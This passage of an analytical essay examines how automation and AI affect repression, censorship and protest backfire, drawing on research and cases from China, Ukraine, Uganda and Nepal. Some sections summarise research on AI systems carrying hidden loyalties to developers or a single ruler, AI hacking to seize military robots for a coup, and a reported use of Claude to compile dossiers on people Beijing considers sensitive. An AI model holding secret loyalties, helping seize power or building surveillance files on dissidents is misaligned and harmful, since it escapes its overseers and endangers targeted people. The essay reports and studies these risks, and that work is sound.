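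Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can now do part of this work. The *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026), published by Human Rights in China, summarizes the AI company Anthropic's disclosure of a suspected Chinese government-aligned operation. From December 2025 to August 2026, its operators used Anthropic's model Claude to write dossiers, "clue reports" for investigators and daily briefings on religious leaders, Tibetan groups and others whom Beijing considers sensitive. Assembling a file from scattered social media accounts is what a human analyst does after someone is flagged. But these operators already knew whom they were interested in, so the case doesn't show that a model can tell opponents from harmless strangers.

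Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found in *The party's AI* that AI now does much of the work of online censorship in China. They also reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still hire people for the cultural and political judgement that the software lacks. The researchers expect that need to shrink.

Even a mediocre automated reviewer would remove most of the false flags. Suppose it clears 95% of the harmless people on the list and wrongly clears 10% of the opponents. Of the original 10,098 flags, 589 remain, and 89 of those are opponents. The officers have about one-seventeenth as many cases to read, and 15% of those cases are opponents instead of 1%. So the shortage of reviewers, which was a strong argument a few years ago, is now a weak one. But the model can't use information that isn't in the records. If a woman's phone was near a protest because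 she was in a bar, and no record mentions the bar, the model has no better basis for clearing her than the first system had.

### The red codes in Henan

Anastasopoulos and Lian take their main evidence of backlash from China's health codes. From 2020, a phone app gave each user a green, yellow or red code based on personal declarations and data from public services. At its peak, the system covered more than 900 million people. A red code marked someone as infected or as a close contact. People with a red code had to quarantine and were barred from public places and transport.

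In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Customers from across the country set out for Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money, and in June they found that their health codes had turned red. According to the official findings reported in China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, two Zhengzhou officials had three other people give red codes to 1,317 customers, 871 of whom had not arrived in Henan. One of the two officials was also a senior figure in the local Communist Party body for political and legal affairs.

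Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports that a depositor in Zhengzhou saw her health code and those of four relatives turn red on 14 June, then green again the same day after heavy media coverage. Patricia Thornton, a political scientist at Oxford, quotes social media users who called the app a "good citizen certificate". Even Hu Xijin, a prominent nationalist commentator, warned that such abuse could threaten the legitimacy of the covid controls. Caixin, a business magazine that publishes legally in China, ran the editorial *Against Abuse of Health Codes* (2022).

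The authorities dismissed one of the two officials, demoted the other and gave three others lesser penalties. Martin calls this method using official channels, and it kept the blame in Zhengzhou. It did not end the practice or the protests. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) describes how some depositors' codes turned red again in July, when about 400 people were planning to travel to Zhengzhou. The city's data bureau blamed "technical issues". A protest in Zhengzhou days later ended in violence, and the authorities eventually announced partial repayments.

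Henan is a good example of backfire, but it doesn't illustrate the calibration dilemma well. Officials obtained the names of bank customers, by means that the investigation never explained, and turned their codes red by hand. No algorithm had predicted that these people would protest, and nobody had set a threshold too low. Apart from the relatives, everyone affected was an intended target.

Automation still mattered in two ways. It let five people restrict the movements of 871 customers who were outside the province, without sending any police. It also made the abuse easy to prove, because a red code, unlike a charge of fraud, had only one legitimate meaning, and a healthy person who hadn't been near an infection could show anyone a screenshot of it. This ease of proof is roughly the opposite of what the case for quiet repression predicts.

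### The White Paper protests and the end of zero-covid

On 24 November 2022 a fire killed at least ten people in an apartment block in Urumqi, in a neighbourhood that had been locked down for more than a hundred days. Residents believed covid barriers had trapped the victims, which officials denied. *The A4 Movement* (Thornton, 2023) traces the vigils and protests that followed in at least 39 cities. A student in Nanjing held up a blank sheet of paper after her university allegedly took down posters about the fire, and crowds elsewhere copied her. In Shanghai some called for Xi Jinping to step down. On 7 December the government dropped most of its covid controls.

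Anastasopoulos and Lian read this as threshold whiplash on a national scale, in which grievances built up under rigid automated controls until people rebelled and the rulers suddenly lifted them. Software did cause some of those grievances. The health code system quarantined people by mistake, without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. But Thornton describes other cases as causing the most anger. A bus taking people to quarantine at night crashed and killed 27 of them. A woman in Xi'an miscarried outside a hospital after people there, possibly relying on a digital cutoff, kept her waiting for two hours because her covid test was out of date.

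Chen (2024), in *Building a Panopticon Through Nodal Governance*, points out that a coloured code has no effect unless someone enforces the rules attached to it. Private security guards and other non-state workers did most of the enforcing, and Thornton blames many of the excesses on untrained volunteers and unskilled recruits. Because the system employed so many human enforcers, the protests are weak evidence about repression that needs none. Thornton does identify one effect that software plausibly strengthened. Unlike repression that targets individuals for different reasons, imposing the same lockdowns, tests and quarantines almost everywhere gave factory workers, students and homeowners in distant cities the same complaint at the same time.

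The reversal had other causes. *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (Pei, 2023) shows that the leadership approved a first loosening on 10 November, two weeks before the fire. By then Omicron was spreading despite the controls, the economy was weak and local governments were short of money. Pei concludes that the protests were a real but secondary reason, and that they turned a gradual exit into a sudden one. In South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing's abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, Deng Yuwen, a former editor at a Communist Party newspaper, calls them a major political factor in the speed of the change. ChinaSource's *The Collapse of Zero-COVID* attributes the rush to local governments, which acted on signals from Beijing and reopened ahead of it. In all these accounts, the government changed a public health policy. Neither Henan nor the end of zero-covid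 shows a government moving the threshold of a system that predicts dissent, so threshold whiplash remains a plausible idea without a documented case.

What happened to the protesters afterwards fits the arithmetic much better. Surveillance had not picked them out in advance. NPR's *China's authorities are quietly rounding up people who protested against COVID rules* (2023) found that almost nobody at the Beijing vigil was an activist, so a search limited to known troublemakers would have missed them. Once they had gathered, the police had a small group to search and quickly found people using phone-tower data, facial recognition and informants. According to a lawyer who spoke to AFP (2022), the police may also have used the health codes that people scanned in taxis.

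The police then looked for organizers, but the protests had been largely spontaneous, so there were few to find. According to NPR, they decided that an accountant must be an organizer because she administered a chat group about the vigil. They questioned another woman for 24 hours on the same suspicion. She said that she had only been drinking at a bar by the river, though a photograph showed her holding up a blank sheet. The tower data had correctly placed both women at the scene, but officers inferred that they were organizers. Most people went home after a few hours of questioning, but the police formally arrested both women in the following weeks. Between December and mid-January, the police targeted at least 32 people, according to a human rights website that Yang (2023) cites.

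### The panopticon bluff

Many people obey a surveillance system that isn't watching them. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could observe any inmate at any time. Inmates could never tell whether he was looking, so they had to behave as if he always were. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments and technology firms get the same effect by exaggerating what AI can do, which they call the "panopticon bluff". Chinese state media advertise the technology. In *AI-empowered safety* (2026), for example, the magazine Beijing Review credits AI with helping to cut criminal cases by 12.8% in 2025 and lists "predictive crime prevention" among its uses.

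The bluff saves the state money because people censor themselves for free. In this argument, though, their obedience rests on preference falsification, meaning that people hide their real views, so rulers can't tell how much discontent there is. The obedience also lasts only until people see the system fail. When a healthy depositor gets a red health code, or women in Tehran walk unveiled past cameras meant to enforce the dress code, fear can turn into anger. Anastasopoulos and Lian support this with research on "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to trust an algorithm less after watching it make mistakes. But that research is about whether people will follow an algorithm's advice. People can think a police system is unreliable and still fear it. They may even fear it more if it makes errors, since behaving well then doesn't protect them.

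The failures in Henan and Tehran also differ. The cameras in Tehran could not make women comply, so other women can see that they might get away with disobeying too. The red codes in Henan worked, at least until the press found out, but they destroyed the belief that the system was fair. If anything, they strengthened the belief that officials could reach anyone. Carrozza and colleagues think a loss of trust can be dangerous by itself, and they cite research in which people with less trust in institutions protest more. That would make surveillance risky for a regime even if nobody saw through the bluff.

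The White Paper protests did more to restore the bluff of total surveillance than to break it. Deccan Herald reported that a man in his twenties went to the Beijing protest in a balaclava and goggles, and changed his jacket in some bushes when he thought plainclothes officers were following him. He got home believing he had escaped. The police rang the next day to say his phone had been in the area, and twenty minutes later three officers were at his door, though he hadn't given them his address. He was left "terrified" and thought it would be very hard to mobilize people again. Other protesters deleted the foreign messaging apps they had used to coordinate.

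Anastasopoulos and Lian advise opponents of such governments to publicize every failure of the technology until people stop fearing it. The advice is sound for prediction, since people who have done nothing lose little by learning that the risk scores are mostly noise. But the same publicity could persuade someone that it is safe to carry a phone to a protest.

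## The case that replacing human enforcers matters most

The arguments so far concern whether the public notices, fears or resents repression. Other writers think the loyalty of the police and the army matters more. In their view, backfire topples regimes mainly through its fifth step, defection, when police and soldiers stop carrying out repression. Automation then matters mostly because it can replace them, and a ruler whose enforcers never defect could survive a great deal of public outrage.

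### Rulers need helpers

The classic source for this view is Hannah Arendt's *On Violence* (1969). Arendt, a political philosopher, defined power as people's ability to act together, and violence as something that depends on tools. A government's weapons are always far better than its citizens', yet revolutions sometimes succeed. Arendt argued that better weapons help a government only while soldiers and police are willing to use them. Once they refuse, the weapons can change hands within hours, as they did in Hungary in 1956.

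Arendt concluded that no government had ever survived on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. She allowed for one future exception, robot soldiers, which would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let a single man kill anyone he liked by pressing a button. She made this remark in passing, and the forecast behind it was too confident. *Reflections on Violence* (1969), an earlier version of the essay, quoted a prediction that robots would make human soldiers "completely obsolete" within a very few years.

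Gene Sharp's theory of nonviolent action starts from the same dependence. In an interview with Harvard's Belfer Center, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth credited Sharp with the idea that rulers rely entirely on the cooperation of people in several "pillars of support", including the security forces.

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan (2016) attribute the success of nonviolent campaigns to large and varied participation rather than to gaining their opponents' sympathy. Such campaigns attract about 11 times as many participants as the average armed uprising, and a crowd that large and varied can pull support away from the leadership, including among the security forces.

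*Why Nonviolence Works*, an unsigned online summary of this research, reports that nonviolent campaigns are 46 times more likely to succeed when security forces defect. This is probably a ratio of odds. If it were a ratio of probabilities, campaigns without defections could succeed at most 2% of the time, which is hard to believe when 53% of all nonviolent campaigns succeeded. As a ratio of odds, it means that a campaign with, for example, a 20% chance of success without defections would have a 92% chance with them. Defection may not cause all of this difference, because soldiers also desert rulers who are already losing.

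### Why police and soldiers refuse

*Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action*, Cebul and Pinckney's 2021 report for the US Institute of Peace, stresses two reasons why enforcers refuse orders. They think the orders are excessive, or they have personal ties to the protesters.

Ukraine's Orange Revolution of 2004 is an example of the second. Crowds protested against a rigged presidential election, and opposition figures used family ties to reach people throughout the military. They built a network of informal agreements that soldiers would not use violence against peaceful protesters. No massacre followed, and the opposition candidate won the repeat election. Strictly speaking, this was not backfire, because there was no violent crackdown to cause outrage. The agreements worked beforehand, by making it risky to order soldiers to shoot.

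Rulers without robots can also prevent such contact, as China's leaders did with the Mongolian troops at Tiananmen. Human forces often obey anyway, as Iran's forces did in January 2026.

Harming unarmed people can also traumatize those who do it. Other soldiers refuse because they doubt that the regime will last. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's research on coups to argue that military units are more likely to comply when they see signs that a leader is in control and expect others to back him. A soldier who expects the regime to fall has good reason not to kill for it. Much like a protester deciding whether to turn out, he has to guess what others will do.

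Defections often start in the lowest ranks and move up. In Cebul and Pinckney's account, senior officers who change sides typically do so because they fear their own men won't obey. In Tunisia, the military's leaders refused to suppress the uprising of 2010–11 by force, and President Ben Ali fled. In Belarus in 2020, many police officers publicly took off their uniforms, but President Lukashenko kept power, so individual refusals aren't always enough.

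Unlike human enforcers, machines have no relatives in the crowd and no careers to protect under the next government. The question is how much rulers gain by replacing people with machines, and whether replacing only some enforcers makes a difference.

### From robot soldiers to fewer operators

In a 2016 essay for Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, Heather Roff applied Arendt's worry to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision each time. Roff thought that dictators would want these weapons at home, though most of the debate about them concerned war. She started from a theory that leaders stay in power by supplying a "winning coalition" of supporters with money, status or other goods. A ruler doesn't have to pay autonomous weapons or keep them satisfied, and could also use them to intimidate the coalition.

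Roff expected readers to call this science fiction, since every past regime has needed people. She answered that no past regime has had such weapons. This is true, but it also means nobody knows whether a regime without loyal people would work.

An unsigned reader comment below the essay describes a more modest version, more useful for thinking about the near future, in which riot-control robots still need remote human operators. The government would need fewer operators than riot police, and it could supervise them closely by digitally recording everything they do. The operators would be unarmed and work in a few buildings, so a small number of armed loyalists could control them. Because no officer's life would be at risk, the robots could use milder force, which would give protesters fewer powerful symbols.

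In this version, automation makes defection less likely long before it makes people unnecessary, mostly by making the remaining people easier to watch.

Cebul and Pinckney describe two ways software reduces defection. First, digital life is more "legible" to a state, which can readily access and interpret what people do. When opponents organize online rather than in places such as the East German churches that sheltered peace protests in the 1980s, the state can more easily arrest them pre-emptively, and soldiers are less likely to face an order to shoot. Second, the few engineers and managers who run the software usually belong to the elite, and a ruler can monitor them more easily than a large force of police and informants. At the lowest level, there may be nobody left to show compassion. Cebul and Pinckney compare this to traffic cameras, which can't let a driver off with a warning.

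The evidence did not yet support the report's claim about small numbers. The report itself describes hundreds of thousands of people posting pro-government comments in China, and China's covid controls later needed large numbers of guards and volunteers to enforce restrictions set by software. Language models can now write the comments, but people still have to enforce such restrictions in person.

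### AI loyal to one ruler

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could slowly lose influence to AI, security forces restrain a government in two ways. They can overthrow it, or stand aside while others do, if it harms them or the people they come from. They can also refuse particular orders. Automating the forces weakens both restraints.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, takes the argument furthest. It concerns AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. A workforce of these systems could be loyal to one person, who would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers or civil servants. The systems could also have loyalties hidden from their official owners.

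Forethought includes civilian workers in the argument because soldiers aren't the only people who can stop cooperating. Arendt thought Stalin's successors relaxed his rule because they realized that more terror would paralyse the country, though it would not cause an insurrection. A ruler with robot police and human workers would still have this problem. But if AI could replace the workers too, strikes and civil disobedience might have no effect.

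A similar worry applies to the bargains that gave people political rights. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) argues that European rulers extended the vote partly in return for military service, and that rulers would have less reason to offer such a bargain if machines did the fighting.

These arguments contradict one prediction from the case for quiet repression. If governments hide violence partly because their own forces might recoil from it, a government with obedient machines has less reason to hide it. Automation could therefore make repression quieter while governments still rely on human enforcers, then more openly violent once machines replace them.

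### What exists and what is forecast

No government has a security force without people. Governments today have drones, remotely operated machines, and software that selects targets. Von Knebel suggests that automated weapons could make soldiers' loyalty irrelevant and points to their use in Gaza, but the report he cites is about Lavender, software that picks out people for the Israeli military to bomb. With such software, fewer people have to think about each target, but human crews still carry out the strikes and can refuse.

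Police robots are also less independent than they look. The Washington Times (2016) reported that AnBot, a Chinese security robot, could patrol alone for up to eight hours, but human staff had to trigger its electric riot-control tool remotely. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) described a robot in Hangzhou that politely warns e-bike riders to wear helmets but has no gun and can't arrest anyone.

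Some newer machines are closer to what Roff had in mind. *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) describes a robot dog at a Chinese police trade fair that fires a net at anyone who raises a knife in front of it, and can respond on its own to more than 200 situations. Israel has installed an AI-powered gun for riot control at a West Bank checkpoint (*Chinese robocop can boost police patrol resources 10-fold, survey finds*, South China Morning Post). At a counterterrorism forum in October 2026, exhibitors showed humanoid robots and robot dogs with firearms. Fan and Sun (2026) add in *Intelligent unmanned counterterrorism equipment showcased at intl forum* that some of the systems on display were already in use, but they write for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and state media have an interest in making the technology look formidable.

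The most detailed plan for riot control without riot police comes from the People's Armed Police, China's internal security force. TechRadar's *Robots are fighting wars and helping to quash riots* describes a scenario in which drones use pattern recognition to find the agitators in a crowd, robotic barriers hem the protesters in, and machines seize the agitators with nets and tasers. The remaining protesters, without leaders or internet access, then go home. A human still decides on each arrest remotely. The plan depends on protests having leaders, but police looking for the organizers of the White Paper protests found hardly any.

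Democracies have few legal barriers to this technology. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2026) warns that no laws protect Americans from police use of armed drones and robots.

### Distance and conscience

Software may also make the people who remain feel less responsible for harm. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people do harm without condemning themselves. They can treat a superior as responsible, share the responsibility among many people, ignore the results or think of the victims as less than human. Police and software companies can blame each other in public, which may also ease the consciences of their employees, especially engineers who never meet the people their systems flag.

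Arendt described similar effects. She thought weapons become more inhuman as the distance between opponents grows, and she called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" because nobody in it can answer for what it does. But she thought such rule was one of the main causes of the unrest of the 1960s, since people could not tell who their enemy was. If she was right, software that obscures responsibility could calm the enforcers but make the public angrier.

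Distance may not always weaken an enforcer's moral qualms, either. A drone operator who follows one man for hours through a good camera sees more of him than a riot officer sees of anyone in a crowd.

### Engineers, saboteurs and rivals

People still have to build, program and repair the machines, and any of them could refuse. Roger Berkowitz responds to this objection in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), arguing that programmers and electricians can justify their jobs far more easily than soldiers and secret agents can justify arresting and killing people.

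He is probably right about how often technical staff would refuse, but each refusal could do more damage. If 1,000 of 10,000 riot police stay at home, the government loses a tenth of its force. One engineer with the right access might disable all of its robots at once. Engineers also tend to have skills they can sell abroad, so they may be freer to leave than a police officer with a pension. A ruler can limit the danger by dividing up access and keeping the engineers under surveillance, but he then has to rely on the people who watch them.

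Suppliers could also refuse, by withdrawing their products or building in limits on their use. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that companies aren't well placed to do this, partly because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data, which makes misuse hard to detect. It also warns that as AI replaces officials, nobody will be left to refuse an unlawful order or to carry it out as slowly as possible.

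Opponents could also sabotage the machines or take them over. Forethought suggests that an AI system that is good at hacking might seize robots that a state's military already uses. It adds that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A hijacked robot unit would be the modern equivalent of the weapons that changed hands in Hungary. But the hackers are more likely to be a rival general or the staff of an AI company than protesters, so the ruler might fall without the public gaining anything. Von Knebel writes that autonomous weapons may become widely available outside governments within two decades, which would help rebels more directly.

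Fear of rivals may deter rulers most. The political scientist Milan Svolik has explained that rulers both need and fear their security forces, because anyone strong enough to put down a revolt is strong enough to stage a coup. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that AI changes this problem without removing it, because it lets the state do more but makes the ruler depend on AI agents and the companies that provide them. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. AI agents lack the feelings that make people loyal or afraid of punishment, so "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in the human sense.

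A ruler doesn't need his machines to feel loyal, only to obey reliably. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this would be much easier to guarantee with AI than with people, whose loyalty can always waver. A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. But the ruler first has to know that the saved model is loyal to him. If its developers have made it secretly loyal to themselves, every copy will be too, and Forethought expects such loyalties to be very hard to detect.

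A cautious dictator would therefore avoid entrusting all his machines to one supplier or commander, just as many rulers now keep several rival security services. Forethought similarly advises democracies to buy military AI from several providers and to prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Either way, several groups of people could again refuse to cooperate. The ruler can reduce his dependence on ordinary police and soldiers, but protecting himself against a coup this way requires him to trust more people.

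## When censorship goes unnoticed and when it provokes

The case for quiet repression requires that most people don't notice censorship, or don't mind it when they do. Filtering software is more likely than a ban to go unnoticed. A ban publicly closes a whole platform or newspaper, so people know what they have lost and usually who took it. Filtering can remove a single post, cut a search from forty results to nine, or make a foreign news site take half a minute to load. These things also happen for innocent reasons, and someone whose post gets no replies can't easily tell whether a program hid it or readers weren't interested.

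### Censorship by inconvenience

The political scientist Margaret Roberts, who wrote *Censored* about China's internet, distinguishes three methods of censorship. Fear works through punishment, such as jailing people for what they write. Friction makes information harder to reach. Flooding buries it under distracting posts, like the cheerful local stories that Earl described. Roberts told Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction* that friction and flooding redirect people without making the censorship obvious. Internet users are impatient, so making one thing slightly easier to find than another greatly affects what they read.

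In Asia Experts Forum's *Molly Roberts on Censored*, Roberts compares friction to a tax. People who badly want a piece of information can still get it, but most won't make the effort. Too much repression can backfire and stop rulers from learning what the public thinks, and she thinks friction helps with both problems. It makes people less aware of censorship and leaves most conversation running, so officials can still read it. The government uses fear mainly against journalists and other people with an audience.

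China's main source of friction is the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites such as Twitter and Facebook. Anyone can get past it with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through a computer abroad, but Roberts estimates that only 1–5% of the population regularly do. By another rough estimate, based on tweets that carry a location, Hong Kong, which the firewall did not cover, had about 65 times as many daily Twitter users per internet user as the mainland in 2014. Mainlanders also had good domestic alternatives in Weibo and WeChat, so inconvenience can't explain the whole gap.

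Roberts's surveys suggest that people stay behind China's firewall because they are unaware of it or find evasion bothersome, so the cost of a VPN may not be the main obstacle. When the economists Chen and Yang gave Chinese university students free software for getting past the firewall, the students mostly left it unused until the researchers paid them to look at blocked news. Years of censorship have probably reduced people's interest in uncensored news, and the government then needs only minor obstacles to keep them from seeking it out.

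Roberts says that visible censorship can draw people toward the forbidden material because it signals that the government has something to hide. This is called the "Streisand effect", after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. In France, news that an intelligence agency had allegedly demanded cuts to a Wikipedia article made the article the site's most-viewed page. These examples are a biased sample, as the famous massacres are, because successful deletions usually go unreported.

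### The Instagram block

On 26 September 2014, protesters in Hong Kong began sit-ins against Beijing's plans for the city's elections. Three days later, the Chinese government blocked Instagram on the mainland, reportedly to keep out photographs of police using tear gas. In a study published in 2018, William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts used the block as a natural experiment, because it changed access overnight for mainland users but not for users in Hong Kong.

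Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 Instagram posts that users had tagged with a mainland location in September and October 2014. After China blocked Instagram, anyone posting from the mainland needed a VPN or a similar tool. Their sample averaged 6,368 users a day before the block and 3,376 a day afterwards, so the block drove away nearly half of the users.

Most of those who stayed seem to have been new to evasion. VPN Express was the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China on 28 September and the sixth the next day. Downloads of Facebook and Twitter, which China had blocked since 2009, peaked the same day, and the rate of new Twitter sign-ups in China rose by more than 600%. Hobbs and Roberts checked whether the protests could have caused these increases instead. Twitter use had barely changed during the first days of the sit-ins, and it didn't jump in Hong Kong, where people had the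 most reason to follow the protests.

A very rough estimate is that 16 million people got past the firewall to keep using Instagram. The figure could be 8 million if users tag their location more often on Instagram than on Twitter.

The newcomers to Twitter differed from the people already there:

| | Existing Twitter users in China | Users who joined on 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Chose Chinese as their language | 39% | 80% |
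| Posted from Beijing or Shanghai | About 30% | 15% |
| Political mentions of Hong Kong | 3% of tweets that day | 1% of first ten tweets |

Almost 80% of the first accounts the newcomers followed belonged to entertainers or athletes. One said they had been looking for a replacement for Instagram and were pleased to find Justin Bieber. Yet by their second day, the newcomers were mentioning Hong Kong's politics about as often as the established users. By 1 November, Chinese-language accounts on Twitter, including news outlets critical of Beijing, had gained 33,750 more followers than expected from the previous month's trend. Readers also turned to Chinese Wikipedia pages blocked by the firewall, including those on the Tiananmen crackdown and the list of websites banned in China. The Wikipedia figures cover readers worldwide, so they are weaker evidence than the location-tagged posts.

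Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect". A person who only wants to see friends' photographs gets a VPN, which also opens every other blocked site. This differs from the Streisand effect, because fewer people used Instagram after the block and the ban did not make it more attractive. It also bypasses the second and third steps of the backfire process, since habit is enough to make someone get a VPN, even if they don't think the block unjust or blame the government for it.

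The gateway effect weakened the firewall for some people, but Hobbs and Roberts did not find that it weakened the regime or strengthened the opposition, so it is not backfire in the strict sense. VPN users reported trouble from November 2014, and Beijing had reportedly upgraded the firewall by January 2015, though nobody can prove that the surge in evasion was the reason.

The block had a small lasting political effect. It increased the number of politically engaged Twitter users, although the people it brought in were less political on average than usual recruits. When the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, the users who had joined in the week after the block included about three times as many people discussing his death as ordinary sign-up rates would predict. Six times the usual number had joined that week, so each was only about half as likely as a normal recruit to discuss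 Liu.

In the interview, Hobbs and Roberts gave four conditions that make a gateway effect more likely:

- The censorship is sudden.
- The platform is addictive and has few substitutes.
- The method of evasion also works for other forbidden material.
- The risk of punishment is low.

The Chinese government slowed Google's search engine for years before blocking it completely in 2014, which may have led users to give it up gradually, without a sudden reason to get a VPN.

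### Curiosity without a ban

People can also overcome friction when censorship stays the same but their need for information grows. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, studied the weeks after the government locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020. The number of people tweeting in Chinese from the mainland rose by up to 40% and stayed about 10% higher. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, it doubled and was still double a month later. If the mainland had 3.2 million Twitter users before the crisis, as an outside estimate suggests, the lasting increase amounts to about 320,000 people.

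The new users also looked beyond news about the virus. Roughly 54,000 more mainland accounts than expected began following citizen journalists and political bloggers, and a similar number followed foreign news agencies. Nearly nine in ten were still following a year later.

To test whether any epidemic would have had this effect, Chang and colleagues compared Wikipedia in several languages. During lockdown, readers of the German, Italian and Chinese editions all read much more about their current leaders. But relative to other pages, views of past leaders rose by 42% in Chinese, 21% in German and 17% in Italian, and fell in Russian and Persian. Readers of the Chinese edition also turned more often to pages that the firewall had once specifically blocked. They were probably catching up on history that censorship had kept from them.

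A government can avoid a gateway effect by not blocking popular entertainment, but it can't avoid every crisis. Chang and colleagues don't know how the reading changed people's opinions. Users who got past the firewall also saw a lot of bad news about how the United States and other democracies were handling covid, which may have improved some users' opinions of Beijing.

### A ban that people mostly accepted

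In 2017 Ukraine forced internet providers to block VKontakte, a Russian social network that was the country's second most visited platform after YouTube. The government called the ban a defence against Russian propaganda and surveillance. It was sudden, it affected a service that people used every day, and everybody knew who had imposed it. The political scientist Yevgeniy Golovchenko compared users just north of Crimea, where the ban applied, with users in Russian-occupied Crimea, where it didn't. Activity in both areas had followed similar trends before the ban.

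At least 90% of the users under Ukraine's ban on Russian social media got around it and logged on at some point a month or more later, but they posted far less than before. In the University of Copenhagen's *Ukraine fights Russian propaganda with censorship* (2022), Golovchenko says that users with strong ties to Russia, who had the most reason to resent the ban, reduced their activity at least as much as those with weak ties. The extra seconds it took to connect through a VPN seem to have affected activity more than users' politics did.

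This data records posts rather than opinions, so it may have missed some of the anger. The result is still hard to reconcile with the view that open censorship usually provokes resistance. Golovchenko argues that Ukrainians had a good alternative to VKontakte, whereas Instagram users in China had none. He predicted that a Russian ban on Facebook would succeed for the same reason.

A substitute can defeat the censor's purpose if it carries the same material. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, YouTube banned Russian state-affiliated channels worldwide. *Information control on YouTube during Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (Golovchenko, Pedersen and Raaschou-Pedersen, 2025) analysed more than 12 million comments on 40 Russian-language channels. The ban ended activity on the forbidden channels, but users moved to others with similar views, and less prominent pro-Kremlin channels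 gained engagement. VKontakte's users, by contrast, mostly needed somewhere to talk to their friends, and a government can tolerate a substitute for that more easily than a new outlet for the forbidden opinions.

### When censorship makes people angry

Uganda is the best-measured case of a restriction followed by more protest. On 1 July 2018 the government began charging people 200 shillings a day, about five US cents, to use any of more than 50 apps, including Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter. Over a year, that came to roughly 1% of the average income. President Yoweri Museveni had said he wanted to reduce "gossip".

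In *Taxing dissent*, Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld (2019) compared Uganda with a "synthetic control", a weighted blend of other African countries that had followed the same trend before Uganda's social media tax. The number of Twitter users fell by 13%, with larger drops among poorer and occasional users. But tweets about protests and rallies rose by 31%, and recorded protests and riots rose by 47%. Tweets on other political subjects did not increase meaningfully.

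One possible reason is that the tax gave people a shared grievance and a signal that others had it too, which is the fourth step of backfire. In the first ten days, more than 30% of the tweets about collective action contained the word "tax", compared with a usual share below 5%. Bobi Wine, a pop star who had become the face of the opposition, used the tax to rally his followers.

The other explanation is that the tax drove out casual users and left the activists more concentrated. This effect was probably small. If 10 of every 100 users were activists and the 13 who left were all casual users, the activists' share would rise only from 10% to 11.5%. A small rise could matter more than this suggests, since people may wait for a certain number of friends to act before they do, but the grievance looks like the stronger cause.

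Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld admit that other events in Uganda at the time could have caused the rise. For example, the authorities arrested Wine several times after the tax began. The effect on protest was largest in the first 100 days. The tax may well have strengthened Museveni's opponents for a while, but it did not threaten his rule.

People can also become angry at unannounced censorship if they can compare the censored news with another source. In 1989, many East Germans could watch West German television, while others lived out of its range. Researchers matched 17,551 ratings of state media from a weekly East German survey with daily records of Western news coverage. Viewers with Western reception strongly disapproved of state news when it hid or falsified major events. Those without it saw the same broadcasts but had less reason to object. The disapproval is more striking because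 people in a dictatorship may be afraid to answer honestly. But disliking the news is not the same as protesting, and how much the lies contributed to the regime's fall that autumn can't be determined from these ratings.

### Shutting down the internet

The bluntest method is to turn off the internet. Governments did so nearly 190 times in 2017, according to a count that Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld cite. Users can't mistake a shutdown for a slow connection, and it affects the government's supporters as well as its critics.

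Navid Hassanpour studied Egypt's shutdown during the 2011 uprising and found that such disruption can increase protest. People who can't follow events from home may go out to see for themselves, and they lose the entertainment that would have kept them in. They also talk more to their neighbours, which spreads the protest to places the organizers never reached. But Anita Gohdes's work suggests that shutdowns weaken organized opposition groups by making it harder for them to coordinate, and that shutdowns tend to accompany heavier state violence.

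These findings are compatible. A loose urban crowd may do better without the internet than an armed group that depends on it for planning. But governments usually shut down the internet when they already expect trouble, so protest that rises afterwards might have risen anyway. There were nearly 190 shutdowns in a single year and few governments fell, so the typical shutdown doesn't bring down a regime.

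### Nepal, September 2025

On 4 September 2025, Nepal's government announced a ban on 26 social media platforms. In response, young people calling themselves Gen Z organized protests online despite the ban. They were also angry about corruption and nepotism. Tuladhar and Singh (2026), in *Nepal's youth revolt, a year later*, describe the 8 September rally in Kathmandu through Icchya Thapa, a 23-year-old who took half a day off work to attend because she was outraged by a system that made the rich richer. She remembers people handing out water bottles and asking others not to litter.

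People died outside parliament that day. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported the next day that police had killed at least 19 people and injured more than 300. After a longer investigation, Human Rights Watch (2025) concluded that police had fired indiscriminately on protesters several times over three hours, killing 17 in Kathmandu alone.

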